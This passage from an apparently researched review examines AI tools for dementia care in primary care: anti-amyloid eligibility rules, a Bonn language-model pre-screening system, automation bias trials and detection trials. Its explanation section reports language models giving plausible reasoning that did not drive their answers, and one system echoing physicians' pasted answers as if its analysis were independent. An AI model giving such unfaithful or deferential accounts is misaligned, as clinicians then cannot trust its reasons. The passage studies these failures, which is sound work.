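Software can break eligibility into six questions. A primary care clinician can answer some of them at the first visit, but others need tests that only a specialist is likely to order.

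1. **Stage.** Does the patient have MCI or mild dementia?
2. **Amyloid.** Does a PET scan or spinal fluid test show amyloid in the brain?
3. **MRI.** Are there signs of earlier bleeding, or severe damage to small blood vessels?
4. **Medicines.** Does she take an anticoagulant, or a drug that suppresses the immune system?
5. **Other illness.** Has she had seizures, a recent stroke or an immune disease, or could another condition explain the symptoms?
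6. **APOE.** Does she have two copies of ε4?

The consequences of each answer depend on which rules apply. A drug's label is the regulator's approved instructions for using it. Expert groups wrote the appropriate use recommendations, basing them largely on who took part in the trials. The table gives a simplified version of the rules as of late 2026.

| Question | US labels | EU labels | Appropriate use recommendations |
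|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | MCI or mild dementia | Same | Same, usually with an MMSE of at least 22 (lecanemab) or 20 (donanemab) |
| Amyloid | Confirmed amyloid | Confirmed amyloid | Confirmed amyloid, plus abnormal tau if the evidence is from spinal fluid |
| MRI | Warn about signs of earlier bleeding but set no fixed limit | Exclude patients with more than four microbleeds and certain other findings | Exclude patients with more than four microbleeds, any bleed over 10 mm or severe white matter damage, among other findings |
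| Anticoagulant | Allowed with caution | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Other illness | Mostly left to the clinician's judgement | Exclude a few conditions, such as uncontrolled bleeding disorders | Exclude seizures, stroke within 12 months and immune disease, among others |
| Two copies of ε4 | Allowed, with a prominent warning | Not allowed | Allowed after genetic testing and discussion of the risk |

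Small differences in the wording of eligibility criteria can exclude many patients. Rosenberg and colleagues followed the EU labels and counted patients as eligible if their spinal fluid showed amyloid, whatever their tau level. Of the eligible patients with full biomarker data, 58% had normal tau and would have been excluded if the criteria had also required abnormal tau.

### Blood tests for amyloid

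PET scans are expensive and many patients dislike lumbar punctures, so a blood test could make it much easier to check for amyloid in the brain. The most widely studied test measures p-tau217, a form of the tau protein whose level in the blood rises as amyloid builds up.

In the study in Sweden, Spain and Italy, the test's positive predictive value in primary care was 82%, so about 18 of every 100 patients with a positive result had no amyloid. An anti-amyloid drug could harm these patients but not help them. Laboratories can reduce such errors by using two cut-offs, one for a clear positive and one for a clear negative. Patients whose results fall in between can then have a PET scan or lumbar puncture.

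The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first p-tau217 blood test, Fujirebio's Lumipulse, in May 2025. The test compares p-tau217 with a form of amyloid in the same sample. The clearance covers people aged 55 and over with symptoms who attend a specialist clinic, and clinicians must interpret the result alongside other findings. In October 2025 the FDA cleared a Roche test for a related protein, p-tau181, to help rule out Alzheimer's disease in primary care. Software needs to record which test produced a result because clearance for one product does not apply to another.

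European practice is more cautious. Rosenberg and colleagues cite Finnish guidelines that allow a p-tau217 blood test when a lumbar puncture is unsafe and PET is unavailable. If the patient might receive antibody treatment, the guidelines still require a spinal fluid test or PET.

Even a correct positive result does not establish that amyloid is causing the symptoms. *Eligibility for amyloid targeting therapies among primary care patients with cognitive symptoms* (Borgström Bolmsjö, Barbosa Djärf and colleagues, 2026) reports that 320 patients had amyloid but specialists diagnosed Alzheimer's disease in only 204 of them. Most of the others had memory complaints without measurable impairment. Software that flagged everyone with a positive blood test as possibly eligible would send many such people to be assessed for a treatment they could not have.

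### How many patients qualify

Borgström Bolmsjö and colleagues provide the best eligibility figures for general practice. Their study, part of the BioFINDER programme, recruited patients with cognitive symptoms at 23 primary care centres in southern Sweden between 2020 and 2025. Specialists gave 607 of them a full work-up, and the researchers applied the appropriate use recommendations one step at a time. The table shows the result for lecanemab.

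| Step | Patients removed | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| Full work-up | – | 607 |
| Other illness or an unsuitable medicine | 180 | 427 |
| Age outside 50–90 | 8 | 419 |
| Body mass index too low or too high | 15 | 404 |
| No measurable impairment, or worse than mild dementia | 160 | 244 |
| No amyloid | 86 | 158 |
| MRI findings | 61 | 97 |
| Specialists did not consider Alzheimer's disease the cause | 11 | **86 (14.2%)** |
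| Two copies of ε4, under the EU rule | 11 | 75 (12.4%) |

For donanemab, which has a narrower age range but no weight limit, 78 patients (12.8%) qualified without the EU genetic rule and 68 (11.2%) with it.

The order of the steps affects how many patients each one removes, because many patients met several exclusion criteria. Among the 607 patients, 102 met five or more and only 75 met exactly one. Relaxing a single criterion therefore adds few patients. Anticoagulant use excluded 98 patients, but allowing it would have made only seven more eligible for donanemab.

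These figures also show how well a flag could work before any specialist test. A primary care clinician can check a patient's illnesses, medicines, age and weight, and can reasonably estimate the stage. If the software had applied those criteria perfectly, it would have flagged 244 patients, of whom 86 (35%) would have qualified. If those 244 patients then had a blood test with 85% sensitivity and specificity, about 147 would test positive, and 73 of those (50%) would qualify. The blood test would miss 13 eligible patients. Real results would be worse, because specialists determined the stage in this study.

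The Swedish doctors also excluded patients whose symptoms they could confidently attribute to something else, such as depression or alcohol, so the eligible share of everyone with a memory complaint may be lower than 14%. However, a third of the participants had no measurable impairment, and such people would seldom have had a work-up in routine care.

Specialist clinics do not necessarily have a higher share of eligible patients. In the seven Stockholm memory clinics that Rosenberg and colleagues studied, 244 of 2,126 patients (11.5%) qualified for at least one of the drugs. This is close to the primary care figure, but missing data had a large effect on the Stockholm result. Only 43% of patients had a spinal fluid test, and the researchers counted everyone else as ineligible. They could not check for microbleeds because most patients had a CT scan, which does not show them. When they also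 counted patients without an MRI as ineligible, the share fell to 2.7%.

Patients' age also matters. Rosenberg, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for the implementation of anti-amyloid therapies in Europe*, studied 410 patients at another Stockholm clinic, where the average age was 59. About 6% qualified for each drug, and the EU genetic rule cut that to 3%, because nearly half of those otherwise eligible had two copies of ε4. In the older BioFINDER group, only 11 of 86 did. An estimate of demand based on one kind of clinic could therefore be badly wrong for another.

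### The Bonn system

The most detailed test of software for this task comes from University Hospital Bonn. In *Locally deployed large language model for real‐world lecanemab eligibility pre‐screening*, Miklitz, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract facts from patients' reports, then applied fixed rules to interpret them. The hospital can run the model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on its own computers, so the reports never leave its network.

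The model processes a memory clinic report in four passes. The first covers the diagnosis and cognitive scores, the second MRI findings, the third the patient's history and other illnesses, and the fourth systemic diseases and medicines. For each item, the model must output a value, a short reason and a verbatim quote from the report. The software enforces a set output format, which prevents missing or misplaced fields.

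A conventional program then puts each patient into one of three classes:

- **Not eligible:** the report contains at least one exclusion, such as an MMSE below 22 or an anticoagulant.
- **Potentially eligible:** there is no exclusion, but something essential is missing, such as an amyloid test.
- **Eligible:** every requirement is met and there is no exclusion.

The middle class is the most useful for primary care because it avoids treating a missing MRI as a normal one and gives the clinician a list of what to find out next.

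The researchers developed the system on 97 reports and tested it on 99 others. Two experienced clinicians classified the test reports separately and then agreed on a final answer. The system matched that answer in 94% of cases. A second version, which used the same decision rules but searched for keywords and patterns instead of using the language model, matched it in 80%. The clinicians' separate classifications matched it in 92% and 94%, but this comparison favors the clinicians because they helped set the final answer.

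The keyword version misread some of the ways doctors write that a scan shows no bleeding, and it sometimes mistook the laboratory's reference range for the patient's amyloid result. It identified only 10 of the 16 eligible patients and wrongly classed four others as eligible. The language model identified all 16, with no false positives.

The language model made most of its six errors by misinterpreting facts. The errors involved beclometasone, a steroid many people inhale for asthma, and psoriasis, which the model treated as an excluded immune disease. The model also assumed that a diagnosis the doctor was only considering was the main cause, overestimated the severity of a patient's depression and misapplied the threshold for white matter damage.

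Five of the six errors in the published figures classified a potentially eligible patient as "not eligible", and one did the reverse. Miklitz and colleagues consider this caution desirable because a clinician can check the quote behind an exclusion, but that safeguard works only if someone reads the rejections. A busy practice would probably look only at the flagged patients and miss the five wrongly excluded, who made up 8% of the 59 people still under consideration.

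The task was also easier than a general practitioner's. The researchers had already excluded patients with other dementias, moderate or severe dementia, memory complaints without impairment, or incomplete records. The remaining patients all had early Alzheimer's disease or MCI that might be due to it. Specialists had therefore done much of the diagnostic work, and the reports followed a clinical template. Few general practice records would include an amyloid result or a suitable MRI, so the system could rarely class anyone as eligible. Its value there would depend on how well it separated "not eligible" from "potentially eligible" using brief notes and medicine lists, which nobody has tested.

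### False flags and missed patients

Wrongly flagging a patient as possibly eligible usually wastes time and money and causes worry. The patient may have an MRI and a lumbar puncture, and may hope for months for a drug she cannot have. She also takes up a specialist appointment that someone else needs. The drug can physically harm her only if later checks also fail, for example because nobody noticed that an anticoagulant was missing from her medicine list.

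A missed patient may progress past the early stage before anyone reconsiders the case, and this is hard to reverse. How much she loses depends on the size and duration of the treatment's benefit, which are disputed. *The value of timely treatment with anti‐amyloid therapy for Alzheimer's disease* assumes in its main analysis that the slowing lasts for the rest of the patient's life, so every missed patient loses a lot. If the effect stays near half a point on an 18-point scale, she loses much less, and she avoids the infusions, repeated scans and risk of ARIA.

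On present evidence, a low threshold is reasonable for a flag that leads only to simple checks, such as confirming the medicine list and asking whether the patient would want treatment. The threshold for a lumbar puncture or PET scan should be higher. The software should also give the reason for every "not eligible" result and show whether that reason could change, because a course of immunosuppressants may end, while carrying two copies of ε4 is permanent.

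### Mrs A

Mrs A's MoCA score of 21 fits the early stage. Rosenberg and colleagues accepted a MoCA of 17 or more for lecanemab and 13 or more for donanemab, and the eligible BioFINDER patients averaged about 20.5. Nobody has asked about her daily life, but this matters less here than elsewhere because both MCI and mild dementia qualify, so the software only needs to rule out more severe dementia.

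Her apixaban matters more, because the EU labels and both sets of appropriate use recommendations exclude her while she takes it. The Bonn rules would class her as "not eligible" immediately, although she has had no amyloid test, MRI or genetic test. Under the US labels she would be "potentially eligible", with a warning about bleeding, but an American clinician who followed the expert recommendations would still not treat her. The software therefore has to name the rule it applied, since "not eligible" alone would hide the disagreement between the US labels and the other criteria.

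The software must never suggest stopping apixaban so that the patient qualifies for the antibody. Her record does not give the reason she takes it, so the clinician has to ask. If she takes it for an irregular heart rhythm, it protects her from a stroke, which could do far more damage than the antibody could prevent. If she is on a short course after a blood clot in her leg, the exclusion may end when the course does, and the software should set a date to check again.

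Apixaban also complicates the amyloid test, because a lumbar puncture is riskier in someone whose blood clots slowly. In the BioFINDER study, patients who took an anticoagulant for atrial fibrillation and had a high risk of stroke had a PET scan instead. A p-tau217 blood test would avoid the puncture and could help her clinician judge whether Alzheimer's disease is likely, but the anticoagulant exclusion would still apply.

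The recommendations also exclude people whose impairment may partly come from another condition, so under any of the rules, clinicians should first address her low mood and use of oxybutynin. An early eligibility flag could harm her if it diverted attention from them. For now, the software should report that taking apixaban makes her ineligible under the local criteria, or calls for caution in the United States, and that clinicians should address other possible causes before reconsidering her eligibility.

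### When the rules go out of date

Eligibility rules differ between regions and have changed repeatedly in a few years, but software that uses outdated rules, or another region's, will still give definite answers. A program built around aducanumab would recommend a drug that its maker discontinued in 2024. Software that copied the US labels would flag a German patient with two copies of the APOE ε4 gene variant as possibly eligible, although the EU labels exclude such patients.

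Outdated rules can also exclude people wrongly. Lecanemab once required an infusion every two weeks for at least 18 months, so a program might have ruled out patients who could not travel that often. Walters reports that in July 2026 US regulators approved starting treatment with injections under the skin, which made travel a much weaker reason to exclude someone. The Bonn rules were already outdated when the study appeared. Miklitz and colleagues acknowledge that current prescribing information is less restrictive than the recommendations they used, and their data did not include APOE, which the EU labels require.

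The Bonn design makes such updates easier because it stores the facts separately from the rules. When a label changes, developers can edit the rules and rerun them on every patient's stored facts without having the language model reprocess the reports. This would find patients whom the old rules excluded but who qualify under the new ones. It would not supply facts that the old rules never needed, such as an APOE result, so patients missing those facts should move to "potentially eligible" until they are tested.

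Each rule should include the drug, country, source and review date, and the clinician should see all four beside the result. If the review date has passed, the software should stop giving a verdict and show only the facts it has found.

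## Explanations and over-reliance

A clinician who can see which rule produced an eligibility result can check that rule against the drug's label. Classifiers and language models can show reasons too, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the software reached its answer, and plausible if readers find it convincing. During an appointment, a clinician can usually judge only whether an explanation is plausible.

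The table gives four common kinds of explanation, with invented examples for Mrs A.

| Explanation | Example | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule that fired | "Oxybutynin on medicine list: review" | The program applied this rule | Whether the rule is sound and the list is current |
| Feature attribution | "Poor word recall: +25 points" | How far this input moved the model's score | Whether the input says anything about the cause of her symptoms |
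| Written rationale | "Gradual memory loss at 74 suggests Alzheimer's disease" | The model can produce an argument for its answer | Whether the argument led to the answer, and whether its facts are true |
| Quotation from the record | "Daughter reports 14 months of forgetfulness" | Somebody wrote these words, if they match the record | Whether the words are true, complete and relevant |

### What each kind of reason proves

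A rule engine's explanation is faithful by design because it shows the rule the program ran, but that rule can still give bad advice. The Linus Health rule that recommended a movement disorder work-up because of unusual pen strokes was easy to trace, yet some neurologists objected to it.

Feature attributions divide a classifier's score among its inputs. Suppose a model gives Alzheimer's disease a probability of 40% before it receives Mrs A's recall score or her mood. With poor recall alone it gives 70%, with low mood alone 30%, and with both 50%. Poor recall therefore adds 30 points if it is entered first, but only 20 if it is entered after low mood. Shapley values, a widely used method, average each input's effect over every possible order. This gives poor recall +25 points and low mood −15, which together account for the rise from 40% to 50%.

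These numbers describe the model's behaviour. They do not show that low mood is evidence against Alzheimer's disease in Mrs A, since depression often appears before memory problems in a progressive disease. A different reference group would also give different attributions for the same patient. Some methods fit a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour around one patient and explain that instead. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the simpler model may not truthfully explain the original.

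A language model writes its rationale the same way it writes its diagnosis, one token at a time. In the table's example, the word "gradual" makes the argument more convincing, and a clinician could easily miss that nobody has recorded whether Mrs A's decline was gradual.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), by Afolabi and colleagues, tested whether commercial models depend on the reasoning they write. The researchers collected answers and reasoning for 100 medical exam questions, blanked out one step of the reasoning at a time, and ran the model again. They counted a step as causal if the answer changed without it. Only about 10% of steps were causal, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), and removing a step improved answers about as often as it harmed them.

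That figure probably overstates the problem. If three findings point to the same disease, removing any one will leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used all three. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) also argues that leaving out an influence does not prove an explanation unfaithful. In its experiments, models allowed more computation mentioned hints planted in the question far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

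A model can reach a correct diagnosis while citing concepts that had no effect on its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) describes a test for this, which deletes the cited concepts and checks whether the answer changes. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that ratings of the diagnosis and of the reasoning rose together across ten models and 3,033 answers, with a correlation of 0.85. The researchers think this rules out superficial pattern-matching, but a model could probably write a good argument for a correct diagnosis however it reached it. The correlation is more useful for spotting errors, because a poor rationale often accompanies a wrong diagnosis.

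Quotations are easier to verify. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the record, and a clinician can read the surrounding sentences, as the Bonn eligibility system allows. Neither check will reveal a contrary sentence that the model left out.

### Explanations tested on dementia data

Kashyap, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering*, tried to make every step from notes to diagnosis readable. GPT-4 extracted clinical features from a medical textbook, and the researchers edited them into a list of 254, such as "The patient exhibits poor memory." GPT-4 then read each patient's discharge summary and answered yes, no or uncertain for each feature, with supporting sentences. A simple linear classifier used those answers to choose between Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia, other dementia and no dementia.

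The method was right in 72% of cases. A classifier that used words and short phrases in the notes was right in 64%, and GPT-4 was right in 48% when asked directly for a diagnosis. Since 47% of the 7,450 admissions had no dementia code, GPT-4's direct answers were barely more accurate than always choosing "no dementia". The summaries came from a single hospital and the diagnoses from billing codes, so the study is weak evidence about accuracy in general practice.

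The readable features exposed problems that accuracy alone would not show. In the word-based classifier, "he" and "the patient" counted towards Alzheimer's disease, as did Aricept, a brand of donepezil. "Infant" and "birth" counted towards no dementia, which suggests that the comparison group included newborn babies. The 254 features made more clinical sense, but one of the strongest signs of vascular dementia was memory loss "less prominent than in Alzheimer's disease", which is nearly a diagnosis itself.

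The linear classifier's weights accurately show how it used the features, but GPT-4 could misread the notes before the classifier received them. In a hand-checked sample of ten features, GPT-4's answers were correct 86% of the time overall but only 50% of the time for forgetfulness. In one case it labeled a patient forgetful and quoted the note's remark that she did not know her home medications. The quotation was genuine, but she might never have known the medications' names. Newer models should make fewer such mistakes, and a clinician can catch the rest only by checking whether the quoted words support the conclusion.

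In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assess transcripts of people describing a standard drawing of a kitchen scene. The model scored seven aspects of each description for severity and quoted passages to support each score. Eight speech-language pathologists then rated their agreement with the model's explanations for ten people, giving an average rating of 3.99 out of 5.

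The pathologists already had each person's diagnosis and MMSE score, so they were judging whether the explanation was plausible given a known answer. Agreement averaged about 4.3 for the four healthy speakers and 3.8 for the six with Alzheimer's disease. It was lowest, at 3.25, for a patient with an MMSE of 22. Such a patient is more like the ones family doctors find hard to diagnose than a patient with an MMSE of 3 is. Some raters objected that the model treated informal speech such as "hafta" as a sign of impairment. Others pointed out that it marked people down for not describing the characters' thoughts, which the instructions had not asked for.

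### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own evidence supports a different conclusion. The main experiments on it come from other fields of medicine.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. These clinicians judged the likely causes of hospital patients' acute respiratory failure from case descriptions, with and without an AI prediction. Their unaided accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an image-based explanation. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. The explanations' apparent benefit of about two points could be due to chance.

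*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically, each diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the loss averaged about 28 points on those cases. The training did not prevent the errors from lowering scores, but without an untrained group the trial cannot show whether it reduced their effect.

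Citations can both help and mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the software's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, judged whether the passages supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what happened when the physician's first answer differed from the software's and one of the two was right.

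| Situation | Good outcome | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software right, physician wrong | Physician adopts the right answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Software wrong, physician right | Physician keeps the right answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

Physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed well supported. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random. The citations may have made the wrong answers more tempting, but physicians may also have thought better of the citations because the answers were already tempting. Even so, a cited passage about the right disease can appear to prove a claim it does not address.

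Clinicians who agree with wrong advice might have made the same error without it. In a trial of lung pathology software, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those (77.5%). But only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction, so the pathologists would probably have made most of the other errors anyway.

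The experiment closest to general practice measured how often doctors reach an AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested possible diagnoses, but displayed them only in a random selection of the consultations. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations with visible suggestions and 40.4% of those with hidden ones. Only the difference of about 17 percentage points could reflect over-reliance, and it could also be due to chance.

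Overall, after adjustment, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. The researchers chose difficult cases and barred doctors from looking anything up, so the gain in ordinary practice could be smaller. The company that makes the assistant is one of the study's listed affiliations.

On the easiest quarter of cases, assisted doctors did 7.7 points worse than unassisted doctors. Software may distract doctors from an obvious answer, but the way the easy cases were chosen would also make the assisted doctors look worse. Cases counted as easy if the unassisted doctors had done well on them, and on some cases those doctors would have done well by luck.

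Clinicians can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which the software outperformed most of them, yet using it did not improve their average accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a similar result from a 2024 trial of GPT-4, in which physicians with access to the model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone, however, scored 16 points above the unaided group.

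Explanations have done little to solve either problem. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which AI predictions raised accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the image areas behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

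Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate the danger of over-reliance in a clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, some of whom used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could not reliably tell the specialists' notes about those patients from their notes about other patients, so there was no sign that the specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison could still have missed a few serious errors.

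None of the studies described so far is an equivalent experiment for dementia. The AD-CARE reader study could not separate copying from good judgement, and the neurologists in Xue and colleagues' study never saw the model's output. Language models have improved since GPT-4o, but a lower error rate does not make clinicians better at spotting the remaining errors and may make them less watchful. In a mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

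### Why errors in dementia stay hidden

A family doctor who wrongly attributes memory loss to Alzheimer's disease may wait years for evidence to the contrary, whereas a radiologist who misreads a mammogram may learn of it from a biopsy within weeks. Most patients with memory loss never have an autopsy, and further decline seems to confirm the diagnosis even when something else is causing it. If Mrs A's memory worsened while she was still taking oxybutynin, her clinician could easily attribute the change to Alzheimer's disease.

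The patient may be unable to correct the record. She may not remember when she started a medicine or what she told the last doctor. If she does object, a clinician may dismiss her objection, even if it is correct, as a sign of the lack of awareness that some brain diseases cause.

The recorded diagnosis then affects later care. Xue and colleagues note that misdiagnosis in older people can lead to inappropriate medication. That medication can also cause errors in later software. Suppose software suggests Alzheimer's disease, the clinician agrees, and Mrs A starts donepezil. A classifier that later uses her medicine list may treat donepezil as evidence of Alzheimer's disease, although the prescription was based on the first program's suggestion. To prevent this, the record should show who made each diagnosis, on what evidence, and whether software suggested it.

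*Black Box Warning* cites a cardiology study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In 10% of cases, patients then received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. In dementia care, such a prescription could also exclude a patient from anti-amyloid treatment.

### Alert fatigue and loss of skill

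A dementia tool could easily cause alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because so many earlier ones were irrelevant. Among 100 patients like those in the Swedish eligibility study, the first-visit checks for anti-amyloid treatment would flag about 40, of whom 14 would qualify. A flag for rapidly progressive dementia with 95% specificity would add about five, nearly all false. Only about 14 of the 45 or so flags would be correct, and the eligibility flags, which can wait, would outnumber the urgent ones eight to one. Software should therefore interrupt the clinician only for suspected emergencies and list eligibility results for later review.

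There is little direct evidence about weariness. Most of the experiments above gave each clinician 20 cases or fewer, which is too few to show whether weariness builds up over months. Cusacovich and colleagues found signs that the assistant helped less when a doctor had seen more simulated patients in the previous two hours, but the result could be chance. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which wrong alerts in prescribing software increased prescribing errors. That harm comes from obeying alerts, and a practice could have this problem and weariness at the same time.

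Loss of skill is a slower risk. A clinician who always starts from a generated list may get less practice at building one and become less able to notice what is missing. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* traces such warnings largely to opinion pieces and surveys. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes two studies with more data. One tracked links between AI use and critical thinking over time but relied on self-ratings. The other randomised 111 medical students to test whether plausible errors misled them, so it measured immediate susceptibility rather than skill lost over years of use. A practice could learn more by having clinicians assess some cases without the software each year and comparing the results.

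### Designs that might reduce over-reliance

A common proposal is for clinicians to record their own view before they see the software's. The dermatology physicians did this and still gave up correct answers when the citations looked convincing. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial of 70 US physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources (75%). The trial did not plant errors, so it could not show which order protects better against bad advice.

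Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. Its instructions were to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers had influenced its analysis. A clinician could then mistake a repetition of their own view for an independent second opinion. The software should therefore finish its list before it receives the clinician's. Recording the clinician's view first is still worthwhile, because a practice can then review the cases in which the clinician changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

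Showing evidence against the leading diagnosis is sensible but largely untested. AD-CARE's reports include such evidence, and Everett and colleagues' system commented on points of disagreement, but neither study measured the effect of that feature separately. Software can also show what would have to change for it to give a different answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a randomised study of 118 people in which participants understood explanations of this kind better than two alternatives and trusted them more. But the participants were not clinicians, and greater trust does not help when the software is wrong. For Mrs A, the opposing evidence should be specific enough to act on, such as "Start date of oxybutynin not recorded; a start shortly before the forgetfulness would favour a drug effect."

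The software can also withhold advice when it has too little information. In the study of 227 radiologists, uncertain AI advice made performance worse, and the AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not. The researcher who presented the work proposed showing advice only to clinicians who are unsure. That would miss clinicians who are confident but wrong, a serious gap in a disease where their errors may go uncorrected for years.

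Abstaining can also leave many questions unanswered. Chanda and colleagues' system checked whether it had retrieved enough evidence to answer each question, and in one large set only 45.5% of questions passed. A tool that answered only those questions would still have made mistakes, because the model used in the physicians' study was wrong on about 14% of the eligible questions that passed the check.

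A dementia tool can limit this drawback by withholding only the unsupported part of its advice. Without a start date for oxybutynin or an account of Mrs A's daily life, it should not put percentages beside the possible causes of her symptoms, but it can still recommend the medicine review and the standard blood tests. For a patient like Mr B, a missing date is a reason to phone his wife, and the urgent flag should stay on the screen until somebody has called her.

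## What trials in primary care clinics have found

Unlike written cases and simulated consultations, trials in working clinics can show whether busy clinicians notice and use software's advice. The dementia trials so far have mostly counted diagnoses and tests. But software can increase the number of diagnoses without increasing the number of correct ones, and even a correct diagnosis may not improve the patient's life much.

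### The Indiana trial

*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports on 5,325 patients aged 65 or over at nine clinics in low-income areas of Indianapolis. None had a recorded diagnosis of MCI or dementia. The researchers randomly assigned three clinics to usual care, three to a "passive digital marker", and three to the marker plus a questionnaire.

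The marker is a machine learning model that estimates a patient's risk of dementia from data already in the medical record. In earlier work, it had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. The questionnaire, the Quick Dementia Rating System (QDRS), has ten multiple-choice questions about thinking, daily function, behaviour and mood. Its developers designed it for informants, but in this trial patients completed it themselves through an online portal. The patient version had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 76%. If either result was positive, the clinician received a message that explained the main reasons and recommended referral to a memory clinic.

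| Outcome within 12 months | Usual care (1,724 patients) | Marker alone (1,300) | Marker plus QDRS (2,301) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of MCI or dementia | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Adjusted odds of a diagnosis, compared with usual care | – | 16% lower, could be chance | 31% higher |
| Any diagnostic assessment | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Adjusted odds of an assessment, compared with usual care | – | 6% lower, could be chance | 41% higher |

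The 31% increase for diagnosis and the 41% increase for assessment are increases in odds, not rates. The odds of a diagnosis are the share of patients who received one divided by the share who did not, which gives 0.18 in the combined clinics and 0.14 under usual care. The share of patients diagnosed rose by about 25%, or three more in every 100 patients. The share assessed rose by about 26%, or nearly eight more in every 100. Boustani and colleagues therefore overstate the increase when they say the diagnosis rate rose by one-third. A conference abstract (Boustani, 2025, *Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Trials*) also reports a 41% increase, but in the odds of diagnosis and from different figures.

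The marker did identify people at higher risk. In the combined clinics, among patients who had not completed the questionnaire, 24% of those with a positive marker were diagnosed within a year, compared with 11% of those with a negative one. But patients with a positive marker were also more likely to be diagnosed in the usual care clinics, where clinicians never saw the result. The marker may therefore have flagged many people whom clinicians would have diagnosed anyway. Clinicians may also have overlooked the alerts, which did not interrupt their work in the first year. The researchers added inbox messages in the second year (Boustani and Fowler, 2024).

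It is unclear why the combined approach worked when the marker alone did not. Only 476 of the 2,301 patients in the combined clinics (21%) completed the questionnaire, and 65 of them (13.7%) received a diagnosis, compared with 290 (15.9%) of the 1,825 who did not complete it. Patients' answers therefore cannot account for most of the extra diagnoses. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made clinicians trust the marker more. The combined clinics may also have been quicker to investigate memory problems from the start, since randomising only nine clinics may not even out such differences. The trial had no group of clinics using the questionnaire alone, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

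Indiana University School of Medicine (2025) describes the method as "zero-cost" and says it takes no additional physician time. That may be true of detection, but someone still has to assess the people the method flags and explain the results to them.

A second trial with the same three arms took place at University of Miami clinics. Regenstrief Institute's *Digital detection of dementia using AI to identify undiagnosed dementia* says the researchers expected mainly Hispanic participants. A copy of the trial's registry entry on Tundra Space lists 3,150 planned participants and a completion date of November 2025. The researchers do not appear to have published results yet.

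### The 5-Cog trial

Software used with patients who already have a concern has produced larger effects. Verghese, Chalmer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-literacy biased, culturally fair cognitive detection tool in primary care patients*, randomised 1,201 people aged 65 or over at one clinic in the Bronx, New York. Every participant had memory concerns, raised by themselves or a relative, and 94% were Black or Hispanic.

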